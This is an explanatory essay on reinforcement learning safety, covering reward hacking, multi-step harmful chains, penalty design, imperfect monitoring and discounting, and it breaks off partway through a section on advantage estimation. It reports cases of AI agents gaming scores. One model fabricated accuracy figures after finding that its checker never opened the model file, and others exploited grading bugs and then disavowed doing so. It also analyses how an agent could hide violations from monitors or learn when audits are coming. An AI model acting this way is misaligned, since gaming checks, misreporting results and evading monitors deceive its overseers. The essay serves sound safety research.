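# Per-step penalties and moral rewards as a defence against harmful long-run strategies in reinforcement learning agents

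## How an agent trained on rewards comes to chain acceptable actions into a harmful result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that write software and operate computers. The designer supplies the rewards instead of telling the agent what to do at each moment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its behaviour collects more of them.

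An agent trained on rewards can cause harm through a series of actions that would not individually alarm an observer. A natural defence is to discourage each bad decision as it happens, using either a penalty or a reward computed from a moral rule. Whether this works depends on how training links one action to another.

### States, rewards and planning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems in the field, illustrates its points with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The same robot can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Its *state* at any moment includes where it stands, what is dirty and how much water the bucket holds. It takes an *action*, such as sweeping or filling the bucket. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action it receives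 a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. One complete evening shift is an *episode*.

Suppose there is dust at the robot's wheels and a coffee stain at the far end of the corridor, with time to deal with only one of them. Sweeping the dust earns 2 at once. The stain earns 5 but takes three actions: fill the bucket (0), roll it down the corridor (0), mop (5). Training pushes up the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards possibly discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps ahead counts for γ to the power k:

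return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the stain is worth 0.81 × 5, or 4.05, which is more than the dust is worth. With γ at 0.5, the stain is worth 1.25, less than the dust, so the robot should sweep. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot has no reason to fill a bucket.

Filling the bucket earns no reward, but at γ = 0.9 it is still the best move. Many algorithms account for this with a *value function*, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state onward. Standing with a full bucket is worth 4.5 at the tap and 5 at the stain. A trained robot heads for high-value states even when they earn no reward themselves. This amounts to planning, even if nothing inside the robot resembles a deliberate plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on how to limit such planning, that ordinary training approximately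 solves the problem of finding the best trajectory as a whole.

To learn this, the algorithm has to work out that the 5 points for mopping were partly due to what the agent did with the bucket two actions earlier. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or penalty is called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. It is hard because feedback in most real problems is noisy and late, and carries little information about causes.

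On an evening with no stain, the robot still earns 5 for every mess it mops up. It fills the bucket to the brim (0), takes the corner a little fast so that water slops onto the floor (0), and mops (5). The return is 4.05, exactly as before, so it doesn't distinguish this behaviour from honest cleaning. The agent arranges the spill using the same foresight that lets it fetch water for a stain. A good robot might take each of these actions on another night. Amodei and colleagues foresaw this case, in which a robot makes messes to earn rewards for cleaning them up.

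### Reward hacking

Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer does not want. It arises because the reward is nearly always a proxy for what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) represents the true objective and the training proxy as separate functions. It defines hacking as a shift in behaviour, caused by optimization, toward outputs that score well on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

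OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way down the track, its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the target points as an example of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra reward terms to steer learning, and noted that such terms can change the best policy unless they have a "potential-based" form.

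The example is useful here because each of the boat's actions is ordinary. Good racers also hit targets, so a referee who judged each hit separately would find nothing to object to. The referee would have to watch the boat for a while to see that it was never going to finish.

Ten years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a small board version of the race, with arrow tiles that give a reward when crossed in the right direction. A hidden score measured actual progress around the track. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model with no training on the task and no description of its goal, repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile and had a hidden score of about 13. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and scored 48. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and every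 size settled on the loop. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, a gap the models had not shown before training.

The loop was not the more profitable choice, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking collected about 24 in visible reward by completing laps. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the trained models never tried a lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. This is a toy board, and the 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged. Still, the result is directly relevant to penalties, because training may fail to find good behaviour even when the reward scheme makes it the best policy.

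Leading models show the same tendency on real work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code instead of solving the problem, and that disavowed such strategies when asked about them. It is harder to say how common this is now. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

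### One step or several

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* reward hacking, the policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. For example, a chatbot tells a user what the user already believes and earns a good rating for the reply. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the return. The slopped water fits this definition, because the spill earns no reward until the agent mops it up, and without the spill there is nothing to mop. Their example is a programming agent that writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. The tests can be correct but so easy that almost any code will pass.

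A step here ends whenever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step therefore depends partly on how the designer divides the task. If one judge evaluates the tests and code as a single submission, the multi-step hack becomes a single-step one.

Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why multi-step reward hacking is harder to catch. There are far more sequences than single actions, and an early action can make the evaluation of later ones unreliable. They give the most weight to the possibility that training produces strategies no human understands. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go the reward is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is only a proxy,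 a baffling sequence that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

The problem may grow with the length of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models chains of up to seven linked data and programming jobs, in which later steps need the output of earlier ones. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had to build and evaluate a statistical model. It read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never opened the model file. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and saved them alongside an empty model file. Reading one file and writing two others are routine steps in programming.

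Across the models Thaman tested, the overall exploit rate ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. The rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose slowly through four, and rose sharply at five. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step being the first one graded on data the agent cannot see, which stops the agent from checking its own work and makes shortcuts more attractive. That is plausible, but the design cannot separate the effect of the hidden check from that of chain length, because the hidden check always first appears in five-step chains. Chain length here also counts the steps in the task, not the steps in the exploit. In another episode, OpenAI's o3 found the answers to a log-analysis task in a stray folder and copied them out with two commands.

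### Three ways a chain can do harm

Harmful chains differ in how the damage comes about, and three patterns recur throughout the evidence.

*Accumulation* is damage that builds up past a threshold. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and so rewards a cleaning robot for the amount it uses. The robot learns to pour bleach down the drain. One capful does no harm, but a capful at every opportunity eventually poisons something. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how small deviations, such as a noisy tool output or a slightly stretched constraint, accumulate over a long task until the outcome is unsafe. The survey is more about errors than incentives, but small harms add up the same way whichever causes them.

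*Set-up* is an early step that makes a later one harmful or makes it earn a reward. The overfilled bucket and the easy tests are examples. Rogero describes another from METR's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. Such early steps are hard to judge because they may be harmless unless a particular step follows.

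*Delay* means that damage appears long after its cause. The robot's spilt water seeps under the floor and rots the boards by spring, when the episode is over and no reward or penalty can be applied to the action responsible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, recommends testing agents for consequences that surface only after many intermediate actions. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) similarly object that most safety filters for agents assess only what has already happened. They train a filter that first forecasts where the task is heading.

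The patterns can overlap. *TRACE* (2026) notes that in long agent tasks, every step may look safe on inspection while the trajectory is dangerous, and this applies to all of the patterns. For accumulation, a small penalty on each action could in principle be enough, if someone sets it correctly, but for set-up and delay, whoever assigns the penalty has to know what comes next.

### Four places to intervene

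The most direct remedy is to change the reward. A *per-step penalty* is a negative reward for a single decision judged harmful. A *moral reward* is an added reward or penalty computed from an ethical rule or a judgement of the action. A *process reward* scores an intermediate step rather than the final outcome. In many systems, a *monitor* (a person or a program) inspects behaviour and triggers the penalties.

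A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and set a *violation budget*, which caps the number of violations allowed in one episode, however much reward another would bring. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact on its surroundings.

A third place to intervene is the *optimization horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards training can credit to an action. With a horizon of one step (γ = 0), training no longer favours causing a spill to earn the reward for mopping it up. It also no longer favours fetching water to clean a real stain, unless an overseer who sees that the water will be useful rewards the fetching directly. Farquhar and colleagues propose combining a one-step horizon with this kind of reward from an overseer.

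Lastly, *policy shaping* changes the agent's choice of action directly, without changing its reward. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) presents a system of this general type for language models. Before each action, the system compresses the whole interaction so far into an internal signal. Once a harmful objective has become apparent, this signal steers the model to stop the task instead of issuing the next command.

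Penalties and moral rewards both act on the agent's reward. For the cleaning robot, a 2-point penalty for the spill lowers the scheme's return by 1.8, from 4.05 to 2.25, which is still more than the 0 it gets for standing idle. A 5-point penalty lowers the return to −0.45, so standing idle becomes the better option. But the penalty applies only if the monitor recognises the spill as a violation, and most monitors would register only that the bucket was very full.

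*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) was prompted by an unauthorized cyberattack that an AI model carried out in an incident involving Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule still yields more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around, and further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum analyses incentives to show what training could favour, but does not measure how often this happens.

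An agent that faces a penalty or a moral reward at each decision may give up the harmful chain, or it may find a version whose steps avoid the penalty. The number of penalties would fall in both cases. To tell them apart, an experiment has to measure the harm done over the whole episode separately from anything the agent receives as reward, as Çağatan and Zhao did with their hidden score.

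## What theory says about the form and size of a penalty

Some effects of a penalty can be calculated without training an agent, and a small example shows most of them. An agent looks after a water tank for ten days. Each day it can either skim off 1 unit and sell it, for a reward of 1, or leave the tank alone, for a reward of 0. The tank can spare seven units. The eighth skim makes the pump run dry, which does damage of 50, and further skims do no more damage. The owner bears the damage, and the agent's reward does not include it.

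Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is the number of skims, so the policy with the highest return skims every day, earning 10 and wrecking the pump. The owner would much prefer a policy that skims seven times and stops.

A judge who looks at one day at a time has nothing to object to, because the eighth skim is the same act as the first. The judge could still apply a flat penalty to every skim as a precaution. If the penalty is below 1, each skim still raises the agent's score, though by less, so the best policy is still to skim every day. If it is above 1, each skim lowers the score, so the agent never skims. The pump is then safe, but the owner loses seven units of harmless sales. If it is exactly 1, the agent has no reason to prefer any policy to any other. No flat penalty makes the agent stop at seven, because the net value of a skim doesn't depend on how many came before. Dividing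 the damage evenly doesn't help either. Damage of 50 spread over ten skims gives a penalty of 5 per skim, which is above 1 and so prevents the harmless skims too.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A flat penalty is a simple case of reward shaping, which early work showed can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on half of each circle and received no penalty on the other half.

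Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account and illustrate the fault with a simple example. Every move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move in the right direction adds 3. A step forward then nets 2 and a step back nets -1. Each trip forward and back gains 1, so an agent that repeats it long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

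The fix is to take back the bonus whenever the agent moves away from the goal. The designer assigns each state a number called its *potential*, Φ, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward at each move. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step nearer the goal. A step back now reduces the agent's total reward by 4, so the round trip reduces it by 2, as it did without the bonus.

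Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Take any function Φ of the state that is zero in terminal states, where an episode ends. Add to every reward the term

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Then every policy that was best before is still best, and no other policy becomes best. This is the "potential-based" form of shaping.

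The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets it out compactly. Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, … , sₙ, and let G be its return without shaping. The shaping terms, each discounted according to when it arrives, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next one. Only the two ends remain, so

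shaped return = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If sₙ is a terminal state, its potential is zero and the middle term disappears. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the potential must be zero at terminal states. Each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one, so any potential remaining at the end biases the total. They add that the condition also applies when a trainer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, as happens to the tank after ten days. In a task that never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

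Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term can change the best policy in some environment unless the designer knows more about it. As with the bicycle, if an agent can finish a round trip with a surplus of extra reward, then in some task the trip will be worth making just for that surplus.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the tank's designer sets the potential to minus the number of skims so far, so that it falls as the water goes down. If the agent skims every day, it receives a penalty of 1 on each of the first nine days, which cancels that day's sale. On the tenth day the episode ends, the potential rises from −9 to 0, and the agent receives 9 along with its last sale. Ten skims return 10 and seven skims return 7, as they did without shaping.

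A better-informed potential has the same problem. If the designer sets Φ to −50 from the eighth skim onward, the agent loses 50 when the damage happens but gets all 50 back at the end of the episode. If the designer forgets to reset the potential at the end, the penalty does remain in the agent's total reward, but only because the guarantee no longer holds. With the first potential, minus the number of skims, that mistake turns the shaping into a flat penalty of 1 per skim.

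The theorem guarantees that the extra term preserves the best policy under the task reward, so a term with this guarantee cannot remove that policy if it is harmful. The same limit applies beyond potential-based terms. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a wider family of extra rewards also preserves the best policy in a given environment. Its method estimates how good each action is without the extra reward, and corrects the extra reward only where it would change which action is best. An earlier method discussed in the paper waits until the last step of an episode and then subtracts all the extra reward the agent has collected, much like the refund at the tank. These methods keep an agent's curiosity from distracting it from its task, but they are unsuitable when the task reward itself favours the harm.

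Potential-based shaping does affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several standard algorithms, a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. An experiment by Müller and Kudenko in a simulated 25-by-25 grid shows how much initial estimates matter. With the ideal potential in place, a learner whose value estimates began at 0 quickly found the way to the goal, but learners that began at −1 or 1 had not settled after 100,000 training steps.

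An initial bias against skimming could therefore keep the agent from ever discovering that the eighth skim is profitable, just as the models trained on the board version of the boat race never tried a proper lap. But this relies on training failing to find the best policy, which becomes less likely with longer training or more exploration. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas in current systems both the learner and its guidance keep changing during training.

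### A penalty on the eighth skim

To make the agent stop at seven, the designer has to change which policy is best. The simplest way is to apply a one-off penalty, F, at the eighth skim. Ten skims then return 10 − F and seven return 7, so the penalty works if F is greater than 3. The eighth skim earns only 1, but a penalty slightly above 1 would not be enough, because the agent can then take a ninth and a tenth without further penalty.

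| Scheme | Return, no skims | Return, seven skims | Return, ten skims | Best policy | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 7 | 10 | skim every day | 50 |
| Flat penalty of 0.5 per skim | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | skim every day | 50 |
| Flat penalty of 2 per skim | 0 | −7 | −10 | never skim | 0 |
| Potential equal to minus the number of skims | 0 | 7 | 10 | skim every day | 50 |
| One-off penalty of 4 at the eighth skim | 0 | 7 | 6 | stop at seven | 0 |

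The condition on F does not depend on the damage of 50. A penalty of 4 deters as well as a penalty of 50, because F only has to exceed the agent's gain from carrying on. That gain grows with the length of the episode. Over thirty days the agent could take 23 skims beyond the seventh, so F would have to exceed 23. A penalty of 5 would pass a test on ten-day episodes but fail on thirteen-day ones. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for every skim from the eighth onward avoids this problem, because each extra skim then loses the agent more than it gains, however many days remain.

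Either version needs a reward that depends on the count, so a judge that scores each day separately cannot apply it without a running total or a stand-in such as the water level. That information is easy to provide in this example. In a long programming task, the judge may need to know which of several hundred commands cause harm in combination.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda, shows that with enough knowledge a suitable reward always exists. If the agent can keep its history of actions and observations within the set of acceptable histories, then rewarding it every few steps, but only while its history so far is in that set, makes acceptable behaviour the best policy. For the tank, the set contains every history with at most seven skims. Theory therefore sets no limit on what penalties and moral rewards can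 achieve when the judge sees the whole history and knows which histories are acceptable. Leike and colleagues add that in practice a learned judge may be unable to represent such a reward, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and that training may not find the best policy.

### Penalties that only sometimes arrive

So far the penalty has followed the eighth skim without fail. Suppose instead that a monitor notices it with probability q. Ten skims return 10 − qF on average, so deterrence requires

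qF > 3

A larger penalty F can make up for a monitor that detects less often. The monitor's detection rate must exceed 30 percent when F is 10, but only 3 percent when F is 100.

Many people first think of penalizing an agent by voiding the episode, so that it scores 0 if caught breaking the rules. Ten skims then return 10(1 − q) on average, so the penalty deters the agent only if 10(1 − q) < 7, which again means q above 0.3. Voiding the episode is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 10, which the designer cannot raise.

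This becomes a serious weakness when honest work earns nothing. If the tank has no water to spare, any skim does the damage, so an honest agent leaves the tank alone and scores 0. Skimming every day still returns 10(1 − q), which is more than 0 unless q is 1. Even with a monitor that catches 99 runs in 100, the agent still gains 0.1 on average. Forfeiture removes the gain from skimming only if detection is certain, and the agent then scores 0 whether it skims or not.

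Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find this pattern in the Hugging Face incident, where the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 result that misconduct is no longer worthwhile once the expected sanction exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the sanction is severe. A human offender can pay only so much, but a company that trains an agent writes the agent's objective and can set the sanction at any size. For the tank with no water to spare, the condition becomes qF > 10, and one inspection in a hundred is enough if F exceeds 1,000.

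The company can also reward honesty by giving the agent credit for stopping, as Gans and Holden suggest. This reduces what the agent gains by breaking the rule. If leaving the empty tank alone earned 2 instead of 0, forfeiture would deter the agent at any detection rate above 80 percent. That rate is still hard to achieve, but a monitor might reach it.

Their more troubling results concern an agent that can influence q. Suppose that hiding a violation reduces the agent's reward by c and lowers the chance of detection from q to q′. An agent that breaks the rule will do it in whichever way loses less expected reward, so the designer needs both qF and c + q′F to exceed 3. Suppose also that open skimming is caught half the time, hidden skimming is caught one time in twenty, and c is 2. With a penalty of 4, the agent does best by skimming all ten units openly, and the monitor catches half of its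 runs. With a penalty of 10, it does best by skimming all ten and hiding it, and the monitor catches 5 percent. The agent stops at seven only when the penalty is above 20. Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 would look like a tenfold improvement to someone who tracked only the number of violations caught, but the pump runs dry in every episode under both penalties.

If hiding reduces the chance of detection to zero, the size of the penalty no longer matters, and the condition becomes c > 3. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no sanction or inspection rate deters every type of agent. They also warn that an AI agent may have to give up very little to hide a violation, since it can use the provider's own resources.

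Random inspections are also weak because the agent may find out in advance whether one is coming. Finding out lowers its payoff by k but lets it skim past seven only when it is safe. The average gain is 3(1 − q) − k, which does not depend on F. With k at 0.3, the owner would have to inspect more than nine episodes in ten to remove this gain, however severe the penalty. Gans and Holden conclude that rare but severe audits, which unlimited sanctions make possible, are the most exposed to this problem.

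False alarms set an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose the monitor wrongly penalizes a run of seven harmless skims with probability f. Such a run returns 7 − fF on average, and if that falls below 0, the agent does better to leave the tank alone. F therefore has to be below 7/f, but it must also be above 3/(q − f) to make stopping at seven better than skimming on. Both conditions can hold only if q is more than 10/7 of f. If a monitor penalizes 40 percent of harmful runs and 30 percent of harmless ones, no value of F satisfies both. For a moral reward, which has to score many actions that look alike, the false alarm rate may well be the tighter limit.

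The detection rate q will also fall during training if the agent gets better at evading the monitor, as Baum warns. In the tank example, a penalty of 10 deters violations when the monitor catches 40 percent of them, but not when it catches 25 percent. Baum says better monitors help but lead to a contest in which even one loss for the developers may be unacceptable. Baum also argues that the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning when nobody scores the reasoning. Reasoning that concludes an eighth skim is permissible leads to the action with the higher reward, so training can reinforce that reasoning. Separate training in good conduct may not undo this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

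The two analyses share most of their logic but differ in outlook. Gans and Holden specify conditions under which rare inspections are enough, while Baum doubts that it is worth patching a method in which more training can reduce safety. Much depends on whether a violation leaves a trace that the agent cannot remove. In the tank example it does, because the water is gone even if the record is wrong. It is much less clear that a subtly biased report or software with a weakness leaves a trace that is as easy to detect.

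Both analyses also describe what would be best for an agent that responds to average returns, but training follows those averages only roughly. A penalty of 5,000 that arrives once in a thousand violations has an expected cost of 5, well above 3. Yet in a thousand episodes with an eighth skim, there is about a 37 percent chance that the monitor never reacts, in which case an algorithm trained on those episodes receives only the profit. Gans and Holden concede that a sanction that exists on paper does not necessarily change how an agent ranks its actions.

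Behaviour also depends on things other than incentives. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes experiments in which language models faced a software test that contradicted the written specification. Under the original instructions, five of the seven models cheated, doing so in 88 percent of their episodes. When the researchers added one sentence to state which requirement had priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 episodes, although no penalty was involved. The result concerns finished models following instructions, so it does not show how further training on a reward would affect them, but it suggests that some violations come from an unclear rule rather than too small a penalty.

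### Blocking the action instead

Leike and colleagues argue that blocking an action can be more effective than discouraging it with a large negative reward, because larger rewards later on can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a buyer offers the tank agent a bonus of 20 for a full ten units. Ten skims now return 30 before any penalty, so the penalty of 4 that worked in the table no longer deters the agent, and it would have to exceed 23 to do so. A valve that will not open an eighth time works whatever the size of the bonus. This matters most with reward hacking, since a designer who has not foreseen the hack cannot know how much reward it will bring in. Leike and colleagues note that errors in the agent's model of the world make the problem worse. An agent that wrongly expects a bonus will accept the penalty as readily as one that is right.

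The valve caps violations at seven. Some training algorithms approximate such a cap by adjusting the penalty until violations fall to the permitted level.

The main drawback of blocking, according to Leike and colleagues, is that people have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. They also need to know this beforehand, whereas a penalty can be added after an unpleasant surprise to discourage a repeat. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes restricting what an AI system can do from changing what it stands to gain, and sees strategies that humans could not have come up with themselves as the central difficulty for restriction. In the tank example, such a strategy might use a second outlet that nobody thought to fit with a valve. Blocking also has the same problem as the flat penalty. An owner who does not know that the eighth skim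 is the dangerous one can be safe only by keeping the valve shut for every skim.

If a blocked attempt carries no penalty, an agent facing an imperfect block always has reason to try again, a weakness that an imperfect penalty need not have. If the valve fails to close one time in ten, and the agent tries on each of the last three days, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 27 percent. Adding a penalty of only 0.5 for each blocked attempt makes trying unprofitable, because the agent receives the penalty nine times out of ten and can never gain more than 3 by getting through. Without such a penalty, an agent that trains with the valve in place has no reason to learn restraint, and nothing in its training would discourage the eighth skim if the owner later removed the valve.

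## What theory says about delayed harm, discounting and credit assignment

In the ten-day tank, the damage happens on the same day as the eighth skim, and every reward counts in full. Suppose instead that the tank runs for years and holds exactly eight units, the last of which the pump needs. The eighth skim still earns 1, but the pump seizes 500 days later, and the agent then receives a penalty of 100. With a daily discount factor of γ, that penalty counts for 100 × γ⁵⁰⁰ on the day of the skim.

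At γ = 0.99 the discounted penalty is about 0.66, less than the 1 that the skim earns, so the best policy is to take the skim. At γ = 0.999 the same penalty counts for about 61, and the best policy leaves the last unit alone. To deter the agent at γ = 0.99, the owner would have to raise the penalty above 152. If the pump took 1,000 days to seize, the penalty would have to exceed 23,000.

### The effective horizon

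The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. The weights shrink gradually, and a reward that arrives exactly at the horizon still has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes discounting as roughly equivalent to dropping effects that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action.

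The table gives the weight of a penalty of 100 at the time of the action that causes it.

| γ | Effective horizon | 20 steps later | 100 steps later | 500 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82 | 37 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98 | 90 | 61 |
| 1 | unlimited | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The horizon is measured in decisions, so its length in real time depends on how often the agent acts. For the tank, 100 steps is more than three months. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated walking robots that acted every hundredth of a second. The two-legged one learned best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, which gives a horizon of one to two seconds. That is long enough to learn not to fall over, but if a designer copied the setting into a task with slower consequences, any late penalty would lose most of its weight.

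### Two opposite effects of a short horizon

Discounting shrinks late gains and late penalties by the same factor. A scheme that gives a reward of −1 now and +100 after 500 steps has a discounted value of −0.34 at γ = 0.99 and about +60 at γ = 0.999. An agent with a short horizon therefore has little reason to begin a long scheme or to avoid a distant disaster.

A short horizon discourages harmful chains that rely on set-up, because the early step earns nothing by itself and the agent gives little weight to the later reward. It makes delayed harm worse, because the agent also gives little weight to the later penalty. A long horizon reverses both effects.

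When harm accumulates, the effect of a short horizon depends on when the penalty arrives. In the ten-day tank, a one-off penalty at the eighth skim had to exceed 3, the undiscounted value of the three remaining skims. With γ at 0.5, those skims are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25, so the penalty need only exceed 1.75, and with γ at 0 it need only exceed 1. A short horizon makes this penalty more effective because the penalty is immediate while some of the reward from skimming comes later. But if the penalty arrives only after the accumulated total has caused harm, as when bleach poisons something weeks after the robot poured it away, a short horizon weakens deterrence, just as it does for delayed harm.

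*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that a short planning horizon makes it easier for overseers to foresee what an agent's actions might lead to, and that a mistake in the reward function about events in the far future then has no immediate effect on safety. But the agent also ignores those events when the reward function values them correctly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it, but predicts demand for far-sighted ones because people want help with long tasks such as running factories.

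A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid long schemes. Farquhar and colleagues, who favour a one-step horizon combined with an overseer's approval, construct a decision problem in which the more far-sighted agent gets the lower total return. It follows a medium-term plan that turns out worse, while the short-sighted agent makes the choice that looks good now and happens to be good in the long run too. A short-sighted agent could in principle carry out a harmful scheme by chance in the same way, if every step looked good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this very unlikely in the real world because such schemes are hard to find without planning.

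Changing an agent's horizon can change its behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated planning agent that could take an instant reward or work for a delayed one. Its discounting gave more weight to distant rewards as time passed. For about 100 steps it took only the instant reward, then it alternated between the two for a while, and eventually it worked only for the delayed one. A test of only the first 100 steps would have shown no sign of long-range planning.

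### Finding the cause of a late penalty

When γ is 1, late harm counts in full, provided the penalty arrives before the episode ends. The training algorithm must still attribute that penalty to a skim 500 days earlier. An agent that has not learned this connection will keep skimming, even though the best policy under its rewards is to stop.

The stated objective and the algorithm can also use different discounts. Schulman and colleagues set out to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards. They use γ only inside the algorithm, where it reduces noise in the estimates but, as they acknowledge, also biases them. An owner who reads that such a system maximizes total reward may conclude that a penalty after 500 steps counts fully, even though the policy updates give it less than 1 percent of its full weight.

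One way to trace a late penalty is *temporal-difference learning*, which passes information backwards through the value function V. After each step, the algorithm computes

δ = reward + γV(next state) − V(state)

A negative δ means the step turned out worse than the current estimate, so the algorithm lowers V(state) slightly. Suppose γ is 1, every estimate starts at 0, and each update closes a tenth of the gap. The first time the pump seizes, the estimate for the state just before it falls by 10. In the second episode, the estimate one step further back falls by 1, and in the third, the one before that falls by 0.1. More episodes strengthen the signal, but the first change to reach the eighth skim is tiny. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay.

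The main alternative, *Monte Carlo* learning, waits until the episode ends and credits each action with the rewards that actually followed. The penalty then reaches the eighth skim at once, but so do the effects of everything else that happened in those 500 days, so the algorithm needs many episodes to average out the noise.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method estimates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better its expected return is than that of the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The estimate is a weighted sum of the temporal-difference errors from the action onward:

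advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

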